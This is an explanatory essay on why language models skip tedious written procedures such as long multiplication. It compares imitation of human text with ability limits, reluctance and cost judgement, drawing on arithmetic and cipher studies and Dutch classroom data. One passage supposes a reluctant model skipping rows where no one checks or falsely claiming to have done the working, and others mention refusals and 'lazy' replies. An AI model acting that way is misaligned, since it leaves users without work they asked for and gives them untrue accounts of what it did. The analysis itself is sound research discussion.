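# Imitation of human text as an explanation for language models skipping tedious written procedures

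## Skipped written work and four ways to explain it

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When asked to carry out a long mechanical procedure in writing, such as multiplying two large numbers with every step shown, they sometimes give a shorter response: a guess, an estimate, the opening steps followed by a result, or a refusal. One explanation is that the models learned to write by predicting human text, and people rarely write out tedious calculations in full, so the models rarely do either. At least three other explanations fit much of the same behaviour.

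Take 4,738 × 2,956. The school method multiplies 4,738 by each digit of the second number, allowing for that digit's place, and adds up the results:

| Partial product | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,738 × 6 | 28,428 |
| 4,738 × 50 | 236,900 |
| 4,738 × 900 | 4,264,200 |
| 4,738 × 2,000 | 9,476,000 |
| Sum | 14,005,528 |

Every row contains smaller steps. In the top one, 8 × 6 is 48, so you write 8 and carry 4. Then 3 × 6 is 18, and the carried 4 makes it 22, so you write 2 and carry 2. In the same way, 7 × 6 is 42, which becomes 44, and 4 × 6 is 24, which becomes 28. One row takes four single-digit products, and the whole multiplication takes 16. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n × n such products, so two 20-digit numbers need 400, plus the carries and the addition of 20 long rows. (In some procedures the number of steps grows much faster. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between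 pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs.) Each multiplication step is easy, but a mistake in any one can make the answer wrong.

Steps like these, set down as text before the answer, are written working. A direct answer has none, so all the computation behind it happens inside the network. A model that has received a request for the full working of 4,738 × 2,956 can fall short of it in several ways:

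- It rounds, multiplies 4,700 by 3,000 and reports about 14.1 million.
- It gives an exact-looking number such as 14,017,328, which has the right length, the right beginning and the right ending, and is wrong in the middle.
- It writes out a row or two, then "and so on", then a total.
- It supplies a short computer program in place of the working.
- It declines, perhaps remarking that the calculation would take too long.

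All of these count as skipping because they depart from the request, whether or not the result is correct. The program prints 14,005,528 when run, and the estimate is within one per cent. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) reports on models trained to leave out steps in algebra and multi-digit addition, and shows cases in which the shortened working reached the right answer while the full working contained an error. Giving only a number is not skipping if the prompt didn't ask for more. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024) quotes the prompt from one test of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which requested only the product of x and y in a fixed format.

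The exact-looking wrong number is the easiest form to mistake for a calculation that went astray. Someone multiplying on paper finds the last digit first, but a model writing a direct answer starts with the first digit, which can depend on carries from everything to its right. Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, found that models often get this first digit right, and with high confidence, without any written working. The models did worse on the last digit, which in the example requires only 8 × 6. On products of two 5-digit numbers, Meta's Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13, which rose to 0.43 when the researchers supplied all the correct digits before it. These results fit a network that computes the rough size of the product and fills in the rest much less reliably.

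We therefore can't tell much about what happened from a wrong answer alone. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found this problem in translation. In some of its worst failures, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had continued with another French sentence or printed blanks, as though for a student to fill in, instead of translating. They recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without the cases in which the model never attempted the task. In arithmetic, we likewise need to distinguish a multiplication that went wrong at the eleventh product from one that the model never began.

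### Training terms

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and a long number usually takes several. In the talk *State of GPT*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) pointed out that the network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. A model that gives an eight-digit answer directly therefore computes it over a few tokens, while writing out the working spreads the computation over hundreds of tokens.

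Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of mostly human text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, trained on up to 1.4 trillion. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In Karpathy's example, a base model asked for a poem about bread and cheese may respond with more questions instead of a poem.

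Post-training is everything afterwards that shapes the model's behaviour. In the recipe Karpathy described, contractors write tens of thousands of example answers for the network to learn from. Other people then rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the first network more likely to produce the kinds of answer that rank highly. Developers have since added rewards for correct results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

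A chain of thought is text in which a model works towards its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which showed that a suitable prompt could get a sufficiently large model to write intermediate steps without further training. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) lists planning, reflection, expressions of uncertainty and apparent realisations among the contents of such text. Written working is therefore only part of a chain of thought, and a reasoning model can write several pages about how it might multiply two numbers while skipping the multiplication.

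### The four explanations

Suppose someone makes a model write all 16 products, or all 400, perhaps by filling in the first rows and ruling out any other kind of reply. The explanations predict different results.

If the model lacks the ability to complete the procedure, it writes out the steps and still gets the answer wrong. This can happen even if it is good at every individual step. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, gives a toy calculation in which each step succeeds with probability P, so all n steps succeed with probability Pⁿ. A five-step problem comes out right about 60% of the time at P = 90% and 95% of the time at P = 99%. Counting only the single-digit products, a model that gets 99% of them right would complete the 4-digit multiplication 85% of the time and the 20-digit one about 2% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected,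 which is too pessimistic for a model that checks its work, but it shows how the same model can have the ability at one length and lack it at another.

*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, from the University of Chicago, reports that models that learn multiplication by standard training never develop the internal structure for storing and retrieving partial products. Such a model fails when it answers directly, but it might still succeed by writing out the steps. An early result on long division suggests this. Earlier researchers had trained a small network on two million questions and answers about remainders, and it got fewer than 40% right. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) further trained the smallest version of GPT-Neo, an openly available pretrained model, on 200 problems. Each came with a demonstration that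 recorded every symbol a person would write on a grid and most of the places they would look. Accuracy rose above 80%. The two networks differed in size and pretraining, so the gain is not all due to the demonstrations. The experiment also shows only what a small model can learn, since it didn't test what models can do without this extra training. Still, it weakens the claim that language models are incapable of written arithmetic of this length.

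The imitation explanation predicts that the model will succeed, as far as its error rate allows. On this account, the model is able to write out the full working but usually doesn't, because it has learned how people write and gives a low probability to text that people seldom write. Once two or three complete rows are on the page, the text resembles the rare documents that contain full working, so the most likely continuation is another row. The model should need very little prompting to continue, and how much the answer matters should play no part.

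This explanation has two versions, depending on whether the human writers did the work. Omitted working consists of steps that somebody carried out but left out of the text. Karpathy's example is the sentence "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska". Its writer looked up both populations, saw that 39.2 divided by 0.74 was too hard to do mentally, used a calculator and checked that 53 looked sensible, but a model in training sees only the sentence. Avoided working consists of steps that nobody carried out, because an estimate was enough or the job was too dull. A model that has learned to omit working should tend to state exact-looking numbers with no visible source, while one that has learned to avoid it should produce round figures, "and so on", and remarks about how long the work would take. Both patterns appear in the list of skips above, so each version may explain some of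 them.

Goal-like reluctance is the strongest claim of the four. It holds that the model acts to avoid long work across many settings and adjusts its means to that end. Such a model would also write correct rows when forced to, so correct rows alone cannot distinguish it from an imitator. The two should differ when some ways of avoiding the work are blocked. A reluctant model that cannot refuse should write "and so on" instead. If that is blocked too, it should omit rows where no one is likely to check, or claim to have done working that it never did. An imitated habit should not shift in this way, except where human writing contains the same manoeuvres. A single refusal is no evidence for reluctance, since all four explanations allow for one.

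Finally, the skip may be a sound decision. Under the cost judgement explanation, the model correctly expects the full procedure to be error-prone, too long for its output limit, or worse than some other method. Making it write everything out should then produce a reply that hits the limit halfway, or a number less accurate than an estimate or a program would have given. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), which studies direct answers to large multiplications, similarly calls writing out every step "laborious and time-consuming" and warns that it can keep a model from using the most efficient method. If the forced working fits within the limit and is right more often than the alternative, the model's expectation was wrong and needs a different explanation.

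Imitation is one possible explanation, and it can easily combine with the others. People often have good reason to leave a long calculation unfinished, because working by hand is slow. A model can repeat their remark that a sum would take too long even when the sum would take it seconds. The same model might skip a 4-digit multiplication out of habit and a 20-digit one because it cannot do it, and post-training that favours brief answers could strengthen a habit that began in pretraining. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which explanation accounts for most of the skipping for a given model and problem length.

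The word "lazy" hides these differences, since it implies that the model could do the job and would rather not. It became the standard complaint about ChatGPT in the winter of 2023–24, and in February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the chatbot should now be much less lazy. Fortune (2024) described the chatbot telling a user that it could not browse the internet for recent material. The user typed "yes you can", and the chatbot then seemed able to do so. That exchange is evidence against missing ability as the explanation, but it doesn't help decide between imitation and reluctance.

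By then, some people had already suggested an imitation explanation for laziness in general, that ChatGPT had perhaps learned that people slow down in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea unproven and reported developer Rob Lynch's finding that answers were 5% shorter when the model's instructions gave the date as December instead of May. Lynch described the difference as statistically significant, but the AI researcher Ian Arawjo objected that the test was flawed (Science Times, 2023). Even a sound result would show only slightly shorter replies, which is quite different from refusing to multiply.

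### Where the imitation explanation came from

The explanation for arithmetic has no single author. It grew out of a puzzle that GPT-3 users discovered in July 2020. The model failed most simple multiplications when asked for the answer directly, but it could often do them when a user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. Zachary Robertson recorded an early experiment of this kind in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. He led GPT-3 through adding a list of numbers by recursion, with one copy of the model returning the first item and another keeping the running total. It managed small additions and struggled with large ones. Experiments like this did not explain why a model that could work in steps did not do so unprompted.

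Reynolds and McDonell had most of an answer by February 2021. They wrote that a model like GPT-3 approximates "how humans write". They also observed that a person taking a test does unseen work in the head or on scratch paper, whereas a model that must give its answer in the first token has no space for such work. They did not say that models skip the work because the scratch paper is missing from the text they learned from. Recchia came close to this explanation later that year, noting that people often learn complex tasks by imitating others, while networks of this type often train with little or no reference to the steps a human would take.

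The clearest early statement of this explanation is in Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue*. Branwen speculates that models do not show their working unless a prompt steers them towards it, because such writing is highly unusual in the text they train to imitate. Instead they try to give the answer at once, cannot compute it in that space, and guess wrong. The page is undated, but the passage mentions PaLM, a Google model that appeared in April 2022, so it cannot be older than that. The passage combines two of the four explanations, using imitation to explain why the model answers at once and the limits of direct answers to explain why it gets the answer wrong. Karpathy made much the same argument to a larger audience in May 2023. His slides state that training text has lost all of the writer's internal monologue, so models do not reproduce it by default.

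Neither Branwen nor Karpathy gave a figure for how rare full working is in human text. Both were describing models that answered immediately unless prompted to do otherwise. Reasoning models now write at length without being prompted, so the remaining question is the narrower one of why a model that will write pages of reasoning may still skip 400 small multiplications.

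## The argument from next-word prediction

Branwen and Karpathy each stated the imitation explanation in a few sentences. Written out in full, as an account of how a finished chatbot behaves, it rests on four claims:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving every possible continuation a probability that matches its frequency in text.
2. Where human text raises a long calculation, the full working seldom follows.
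3. A base model therefore gives full working a low probability.
4. Post-training leaves enough of this tendency in place to shape the chatbot's replies.

The claim about base models follows from the two claims above it, but the claim about chatbots does not, and that is the main reason to doubt the explanation.

The claim about rewards is a piece of mathematics. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text a fraction p of documents go on to show working, and that a model gives working the probability q. The training loss on each document is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next, so the average loss is

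−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and this is smallest when q = p. If 5% of documents show working, a model that gives it 5% has an average loss of 0.20. Giving it 50% raises the loss to 0.69, and giving it 1% raises the loss to 0.24. A model that always showed its working would be a worse predictor of this text, however good its arithmetic. The loss does favour correct products, but only because correct products are what people usually write down.

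### A mixture over kinds of document

Most prompts are new, so a model can't simply count what followed them in training. It has to generalise from documents that resemble the prompt, and these come in several kinds. The chance of written working is then a weighted average:

P(working | prompt) = sum over g of P(g | prompt) × P(working | g, n)

g is a kind of document, and n is the number of digits in each number. P(g | prompt) is the probability of that kind of document given the prompt, and P(working | g, n) is how often such documents show full working for numbers of that length.

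In an invented example, a model is asked to multiply two 3-digit numbers. It puts 90% of the weight on reports and forum posts, which show working 1% of the time, and 10% on lessons, which show it 80% of the time. The chance that the model shows working is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089, or 8.9%. Rewording the prompt to read like a school exercise might raise the weight on lessons to 60%. The chance that the same model shows working for the same multiplication is then 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.484, or 48.4%.

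Lessons rarely work through very long numbers, so their figure should fall as n grows. Continuing with invented figures:

| Digits in each number | Lessons that show working | Chance with 10% of weight on lessons | Chance with 60% of weight on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 8.9% | 48.4% |
| 6 | 20% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Rewording the prompt to sound like a classroom does not help with 20-digit multiplications, because even lessons don't include the written working for numbers that long. If imitation were the full explanation, such prompts should therefore work well on short multiplications and poorly on long ones.

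The weights also change as the model writes. Once the text contains full working for one 3-digit product, the weight on lessons rises from 10% to 0.08 ÷ 0.089, or about 90%. A second multiplication of the same size in the same document would then get full working about 72% of the time. A single worked example in a prompt could therefore make an imitator much more likely to write out full working.

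A model can also stop partway through a long calculation, as human writers do when they write "and so on". If a writer has a 99% chance of continuing after each single-digit product, they will get through all 16 products of a 4-digit multiplication about 85% of the time, and all 400 products of a 20-digit one about 2% of the time. A 1% chance of error on each product would give the same success rates. A graph of success against length therefore can't distinguish a model that stops early from one that makes mistakes, so somebody has to read the replies to tell which happened.

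The idea of a hidden document type has a theoretical basis. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) argued that a model must infer the "latent concept" behind a whole document to predict it coherently, and that it makes the same inference from the examples in a prompt. They proved that this works under certain conditions for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with states that a reader cannot see, and reproduced the effect with small networks on synthetic data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats a model's output as inference over concepts learned in pretraining and evoked by the prompt. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* reports that, in settings where theory identifies the hidden source of a text, the internal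 vectors of next-word predictors encode a probability distribution over that source. These results make the formula a reasonable model of pretraining, but they do not show that a large model sorts arithmetic prompts into lessons and reports, which are categories used here for convenience.

### Omitted and avoided working

The formula treats all text without full working as one category, but models learn to omit working and to avoid doing it from different kinds of documents. An invoice for 4,738 units at a price of 2,956 each shows only the total, 14,005,528, which someone found with a calculator. A model can't compute that number in a few tokens, but an eight-digit guess is a better prediction of what an invoice contains than "about 14 million", so the model learns to produce exact-looking digits. It learns to estimate and complain from documents like a forum post that says "call it 14 million,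 I'm not doing that by hand".

A model that copies the forum post can be as accurate as its author, because an estimate needs no hidden calculation. The invoice was accurate because of a calculation that doesn't appear in the text, and a model that copies the invoice's form does so without that calculation. Closer imitation of an invoice also makes the model's wrong answer look more confident.

One conjecture is that omitted working may also explain why a reasoning model writes for pages and still skips the steps of a multiplication. A physics solution can discuss its method at length and then give a product in a single line. A model that learned from such text could be likely to reason aloud but unlikely to write out its arithmetic.

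Exact-looking digits are weak evidence for any of this, since any model that answers directly has to produce some digits. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, by Deng and colleagues, explains those digits without reference to human habits. It describes a U-shaped pattern in accuracy across the digits of the answer, which matches how well the simplest available shortcuts (those that need the fewest input tokens) work at each position. On this account, models learn these shortcuts first and more complex patterns later, and never learn the algorithm for multiplication. That could explain why a guess is right at the ends and wrong in the middle, but not why the model guessed when the user had asked for the steps, which is what imitation is supposed to explain.

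### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known tests of whether text frequencies affect how well language models do tasks that have nothing to do with frequency. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. The researchers reasoned that a model trained this way should do better on tasks that are common in text, and on problems whose answers are probable sequences of words, even when only one answer is correct.

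The argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). Suppose the input is a message in rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one decoded message fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others, and P(output), which is how common each message is, should make no difference. But a network estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, so several messages remain possible, and P(output) then favours the one most like ordinary text.

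GPT-4, the stronger of the two models in the 2023 tests, behaved in this way. It decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A message about names that "were chanted for security reasons" came out with "changed" in place of "chanted". In one message with a rarer shift of ten places, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The researchers also compared common and rare versions of tasks that are about equally complex:

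| Task | GPT-4 on the common version | GPT-4 on the rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |

In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. In a control test, GPT-4 scored 82% at sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, two orders that appeared about equally often in the same sample.

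The arithmetic result is the closest to written multiplication. The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 applied it more accurately when the prompt mentioned temperature, even for inputs above 500, which seldom appear in conversions. In the mixture, the word "Celsius" shifts weight towards documents that contain the right kind of number pair. But a generic sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped, so the mention of temperature can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication also fell from 46% with the numbers in digits to 17% with the same numbers in words that alternated capital and small letters.

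*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, extended the tests to five models and found the same broad pattern. Its counting results complicate the idea that round figures show that a model skipped the working. Accuracy often jumped when the number of words in a list was a multiple of ten. In the earlier paper, GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30. It had no estimate to copy, but 30 is a more common number than 29.

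These scores all measure accuracy, mostly on direct answers. McCoy and colleagues did not test whether the model would carry out a long procedure when asked. They also claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any task is impossible. Their results support the general premise that the statistics of text affect performance even on tasks with a single right answer, but they don't show that a model skips written steps because human writers do.

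If full working is rare in text, a base model gives it a low probability and has also had little practice at it, so the model may lack the ability to do it. A poor score on a rare task can't show which effect is responsible, because both have the same cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports experiments that make lack of practice a plausible explanation. Models trained from scratch in an artificial environment produced written reasoning that broke down when the task, length or format moved away from the training data. A model that had only seen worked multiplications of three or four digits might fail at 20 digits in the same way, even if it wrote out the working.

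Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, came closer to separating ability from habit. They gave GPT-4 single words encoded in shift ciphers like rot-13, with shifts from 1 to 25 places. It scored zero at most shifts without written steps, and averaged 32% when the prompt led it through the letters one at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic of shifting, although the numerical version didn't require it to know the order of the alphabet.

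The same experiment shows that the probability of the text still affects a model's answers when it writes out the steps. With written steps, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew longer, as it would if each operation carried some risk of error. But it rose again at a shift of 13, which is the longest shift for a model that can count in either direction and also the most common one online. A model that writes out every step may therefore still have filled in some of them with likely-looking text. Requiring every step is useful because it makes such errors visible, but it doesn't remove them.

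### The follow-up on o1

Those models answered immediately or followed an example in the prompt. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It scored much higher than the earlier models but, like them, was more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

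Task frequency mattered less for o1 than for earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, and the researchers had to make two tasks harder to see a gap. In one, every word in the list to be sorted began with the letter i, and o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

The length of o1's reasoning is more relevant to skipping than its accuracy. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its number of tokens, and o1 used more tokens for improbable answers than for probable ones. On acronyms it scored 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but used far more tokens on the second letters. If o1 were crudely imitating human text, writing little about unfamiliar problems because there is little to copy, we wouldn't expect this. o1 adjusted how much it wrote to the difficulty, most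 likely because of its reinforcement learning. The token counts don't show what the extra text contained, though, and it may have been rechecking and false starts with no complete procedure.

Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so its percentages are out of date. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the original account and its cipher result as an example of explaining a system by the problem it has to solve, but does not test a newer reasoning model.

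### O'Neil's reading of Tower of Hanoi

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil applied a similar idea to a long procedure in *We should not describe LRM's as “thinking”* (2025), a post on her blog mathbabe. She was responding to an Apple paper in which, by her summary, every model failed at Tower of Hanoi with ten or more discs. She concluded that models on this puzzle are "predicting the next word in someone's blog post".

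The argument works well as a description of where a base model would start. A typical post about the Tower of Hanoi explains that you move a tower by moving everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, moving the largest disc, and putting the rest back on top. The post may list the seven moves for three discs and give the formula for the number of moves with more discs. Its writer has no reason to print all 1,023 moves for ten discs. A model that continued such a post would state the rule, give a few moves and stop.

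O'Neil goes further and concludes that the models understand nothing. She points out that the puzzle is no harder with ten discs than with nine, and that her 16-year-old son found the general solution in about three minutes. The rule is indeed no harder, but the written list grows from 511 moves to 1,023. Her son showed his understanding by finding the rule, and she doesn't mention asking him to write out the moves. By that standard, a model that explains the rule correctly and then stops has done much of what he did.

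Her two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. If a model is continuing a blog post, a good continuation stops early, so stopping is little evidence of what the model could do if the text called for every move. A model could equally have learned the rule but be poor at tracking discs over a thousand steps. She also cites a failure in which reasoning models sometimes found the right answer to an easy problem, kept working and finished with a wrong one. People seldom publish solutions like that, so the models' later training is a likelier source than blog posts.

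### Where the argument runs out

Some training text shows full working, even though the average is low. Textbooks contain it, and so do logs from programs that print every step. A program can list 400 products as easily as 16. If the mixture gave 5% of its weight to another invented group, program logs that show working 95% of the time at any length, the chance of working for two 20-digit numbers would rise from 1.0% to 5.7%. A prompt that resembled such a log and moved 60% of the weight there would raise it to 57.4%. The decline with length in the earlier example therefore comes from the lessons, and a model could avoid it by imitating a different source. Real logs may help less, since most programs print only the result.

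The mixture also gives a probability, which may not match how often a chatbot shows its working. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues, the models always chose the most probable next token. If one token decided between working and a direct answer, a model under that setting would never show its working when the probability of doing so was 48.4% and would always show it at 51%, so a small change of wording could look like a change in the model's character. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found a related distortion when models had to draw random samples from a stated distribution. When asked for numbers between 1 and 100 without a chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen3 returned only 42. Drawing random numbers on request is a different task from continuing a document, but the result is a reason not to read 8.9% as the share of replies in which a chatbot would show its working.

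The largest gap in the argument is post-training. McCoy and colleagues left it out of their analysis and conjectured that next-word prediction matters more because it takes up most of training. But the length of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect on a model's default behavior. If rewards for correct answers multiplied the odds of written working by 20, a base model's rate of 8.9% would rise to 66%. If rewards for short replies instead divided the odds by ten, the rate would fall to about 1%. Chatbots trained on the same human text could therefore end up showing their working nearly always or hardly ever.

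## What people write when a calculation is long

The imitation explanation works only if full working is rare in the text that models learn from. That could be true even if people often write out long calculations. Education researchers have found that many children write down their working when they have paper in front of them.

### Pupils with space for working

The most detailed figures come from the Netherlands. Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues (2009), in *Solution strategies and achievement in Dutch complex arithmetic*, analysed the booklets of 1,618 pupils who sat national tests at the end of primary school in 1997 or 2004. The tests contained 19 division problems, such as 872 ÷ 4 and 13,592 ÷ 16. Each problem had blank space beside it, and in 2004 both the printed instructions and the examiner reminded pupils that they could use it. The researchers classified every response by what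 the pupil had put on paper:

| What the pupil wrote | 1997 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional long division | 35% | 13% |
| Subtraction of multiples, or splitting the numbers | 21% | 24% |
| Only an answer | 26% | 44% |
| Nothing, unclear or erased work, or a wrong method | 18% | 19% |

By 2004, bare answers outnumbered the two written methods combined. Multiplication changed less, with bare answers rising from 17% to 25% on the problems that appeared in both years, such as 38 × 56.

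More pupils used a written method when the division was harder. In 2004, 61% gave a bare answer to 872 ÷ 4, but only 35% did so for 9,157 ÷ 14. The share using either of the two written methods rose from 23% to 44%, still fewer than half. The share in the table's last category rose less, from 16% to 21%.

Both written methods were more accurate than bare answers in both years, and the gap was widest for weak and medium pupils. Weak pupils were also the most likely to write nothing down, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with differences between the pupils. Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, dealt with this by testing 362 pupils twice. In the first part, pupils could write down their working or not, as they liked. Some of the results were:

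| Problem | Pupils who wrote only an answer | Correct without working | Correct with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 864 ÷ 36 or 782 ÷ 34 | 12% | 57% | 79% |
| 938 ÷ 14 or 936 ÷ 12 | 12% | 40% | 75% |
| 3,240 ÷ 4 | 43% | 81% | 79% |
| 663 ÷ 3 | 65% | 95% | 90% |

About 40% of the pupils wrote out their working on the harder problems and did the easier ones in their heads. About another 40% wrote fairly consistently, and about 20% mostly worked in their heads. In the second part, all the pupils had to show their working on close variants of four problems, and the researchers warned them that an answer without working would count as wrong. Pupils who had previously worked in their heads did better, by the equivalent of a rise from 50% to 66% correct. Those who had already written their working did not improve, so practice is unlikely to explain the gain.

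Requiring the pupils to write out their working is similar to making a model write out every row. The pupils were able to do it but had skipped it. If they had decided it wasn't worth the effort, they misjudged how much it would improve their accuracy, although they may have saved some time, which the researchers didn't record. Strong and weak pupils improved by about the same amount.

The researchers also interviewed 89 pupils about problems on which they had written only an answer. In 92% of cases, the pupil reported working it out mentally. This is omitted working, because the pupils did the steps but didn't write them down. Guesses and estimates were common on only one problem, a division with a decimal answer, where they accounted for 27% of the 41 responses that the interviews covered. The pupils were recalling their methods an hour or more later, so some may have made them sound more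 orderly than they were. On paper, a careful mental division looks the same as a lucky guess, so a model that learned from such answers could not tell them apart.

Even written working leaves steps out, and Dutch schools teach pupils to leave out more of them as they improve. To divide 736 by 32, a beginner might take away five 32s at a time, subtracting 160 four times before dealing with the last 96. A more advanced pupil takes away twenty 32s at once and needs only two subtractions. Pupils who took small steps got the first problem in the table right 39% of the time, compared with 83% for those who took large steps in the standard layout. Weaker pupils may have preferred small steps, but each extra subtraction also adds a chance of error.

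Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 2,956 on paper writes four rows of partial products and a total, and does the 16 single-digit multiplications mentally. A model prompted to write out all 16 has to write more than people normally do, even when they show their working.

Other Dutch results count against a general human preference for avoiding procedures. Some problems have a shortcut. For example, 2,475 ÷ 25 is one less than 2,500 ÷ 25. Hickendorff (2018) found that sixth graders used shortcuts on only 6% to 21% of such problems, depending on the type. Telling them to look for one helped with addition and multiplication but not with subtraction and division, and the shortcuts were no more accurate than the standard methods. In *Training Can Increase Students' Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018) studied 147 sixth graders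 of below-average mathematical level and found that training can raise both.

These studies cover twelve-year-olds and numbers of at most five digits. An adult with a phone has little reason to work through two 20-digit numbers on paper, and the Dutch data don't cover that case. They do show that a large share of people write at least the main steps when the numbers are typical of schoolwork and paper is available, so the claim that "people rarely write out calculations" is too broad.

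### From scrap paper to published text

Pupils' test booklets and most other scrap paper rarely end up in training data. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the general problem that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, people write much more about murder than about breathing, even though murders are rare and everyone breathes all day.

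Published text could greatly understate how often people write out long calculations. Suppose, for illustration, that people do 1,000 long multiplications, 100 of them on paper, and publish 200 of the results and one sheet of working. Then 0.5% of the published results would come with working, although people wrote out 10% of the calculations. A model trained on that text would learn the 0.5% rate.

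Calculators leave even more of the working out of written text, because the steps happen inside the machine and the writer can't publish them. Missing working in an invoice or a news story is therefore not evidence that the writer found the calculation tedious.

Reporting bias can also make written working look more common than it is. Teachers and textbook writers publish worked examples because their readers can't yet do the procedure, so written multiplication could make up a much larger share of a corpus with many lessons than it does of adult life. Because reporting bias can make working look either more or less common, nobody can tell how often it appears in text just by thinking about what people do.

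Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and try to recover the missing reasoning for use in training. They split pages from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, into chunks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the background and reasoning missing from each one. They then continued training TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the expanded pages and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

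| Further training data | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 5.7% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased in a step-by-step style | 19.4% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts added | 25.4% |

The small model clearly learned more from text with the steps restored. But the paraphrases produced about 70% of the same gain, so much of it could come from a stronger model explaining the material. The researchers partly addressed this by having the small model write the missing thoughts itself, train on them and then write better ones. It improved over at least three rounds.

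The experiment is good evidence that missing steps make text harder to learn from, but only indirect evidence about skipping, because it measured correct answers and not whether the model showed its working. The restored reasoning also has gaps. One printed solution finds two consecutive squares that differ by 35. It takes several lines to reach n = 17, then states that 17² is 289 and 18² is 324 without showing the multiplication. Adding reasoning to a corpus may therefore add very little written arithmetic.

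### What corpus studies have linked to numerical behaviour

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of a model's arithmetic with its training corpus. The researchers counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, an openly available collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. They then asked three models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The prompts asked for a direct answer.

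With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the first factors was 77.6 percentage points higher than on the least frequent tenth. Multiplying by 24 instead of 23 changed accuracy by more than 20 points, although even the rarer numbers appeared in the Pile millions of times. For addition, where the model scored 88%, the gap between the most and least frequent tenths was 16.8 points.

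Razeghi and colleagues made no claim about cause. An obvious alternative explanation is that common numbers are often round, and round numbers are easier to multiply. In a related test, the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. With 16 examples in the prompt, it scored 100%, and the gap between common and rare numbers disappeared. Frequency may matter less when a simple rule is available, or some of its apparent effect may be due to difficulty.

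In either case, the study measures how well an old and fairly small model answered directly. The results fit the view that direct answers rely on familiar numbers, but they don't show whether the model would have written out its working if asked.

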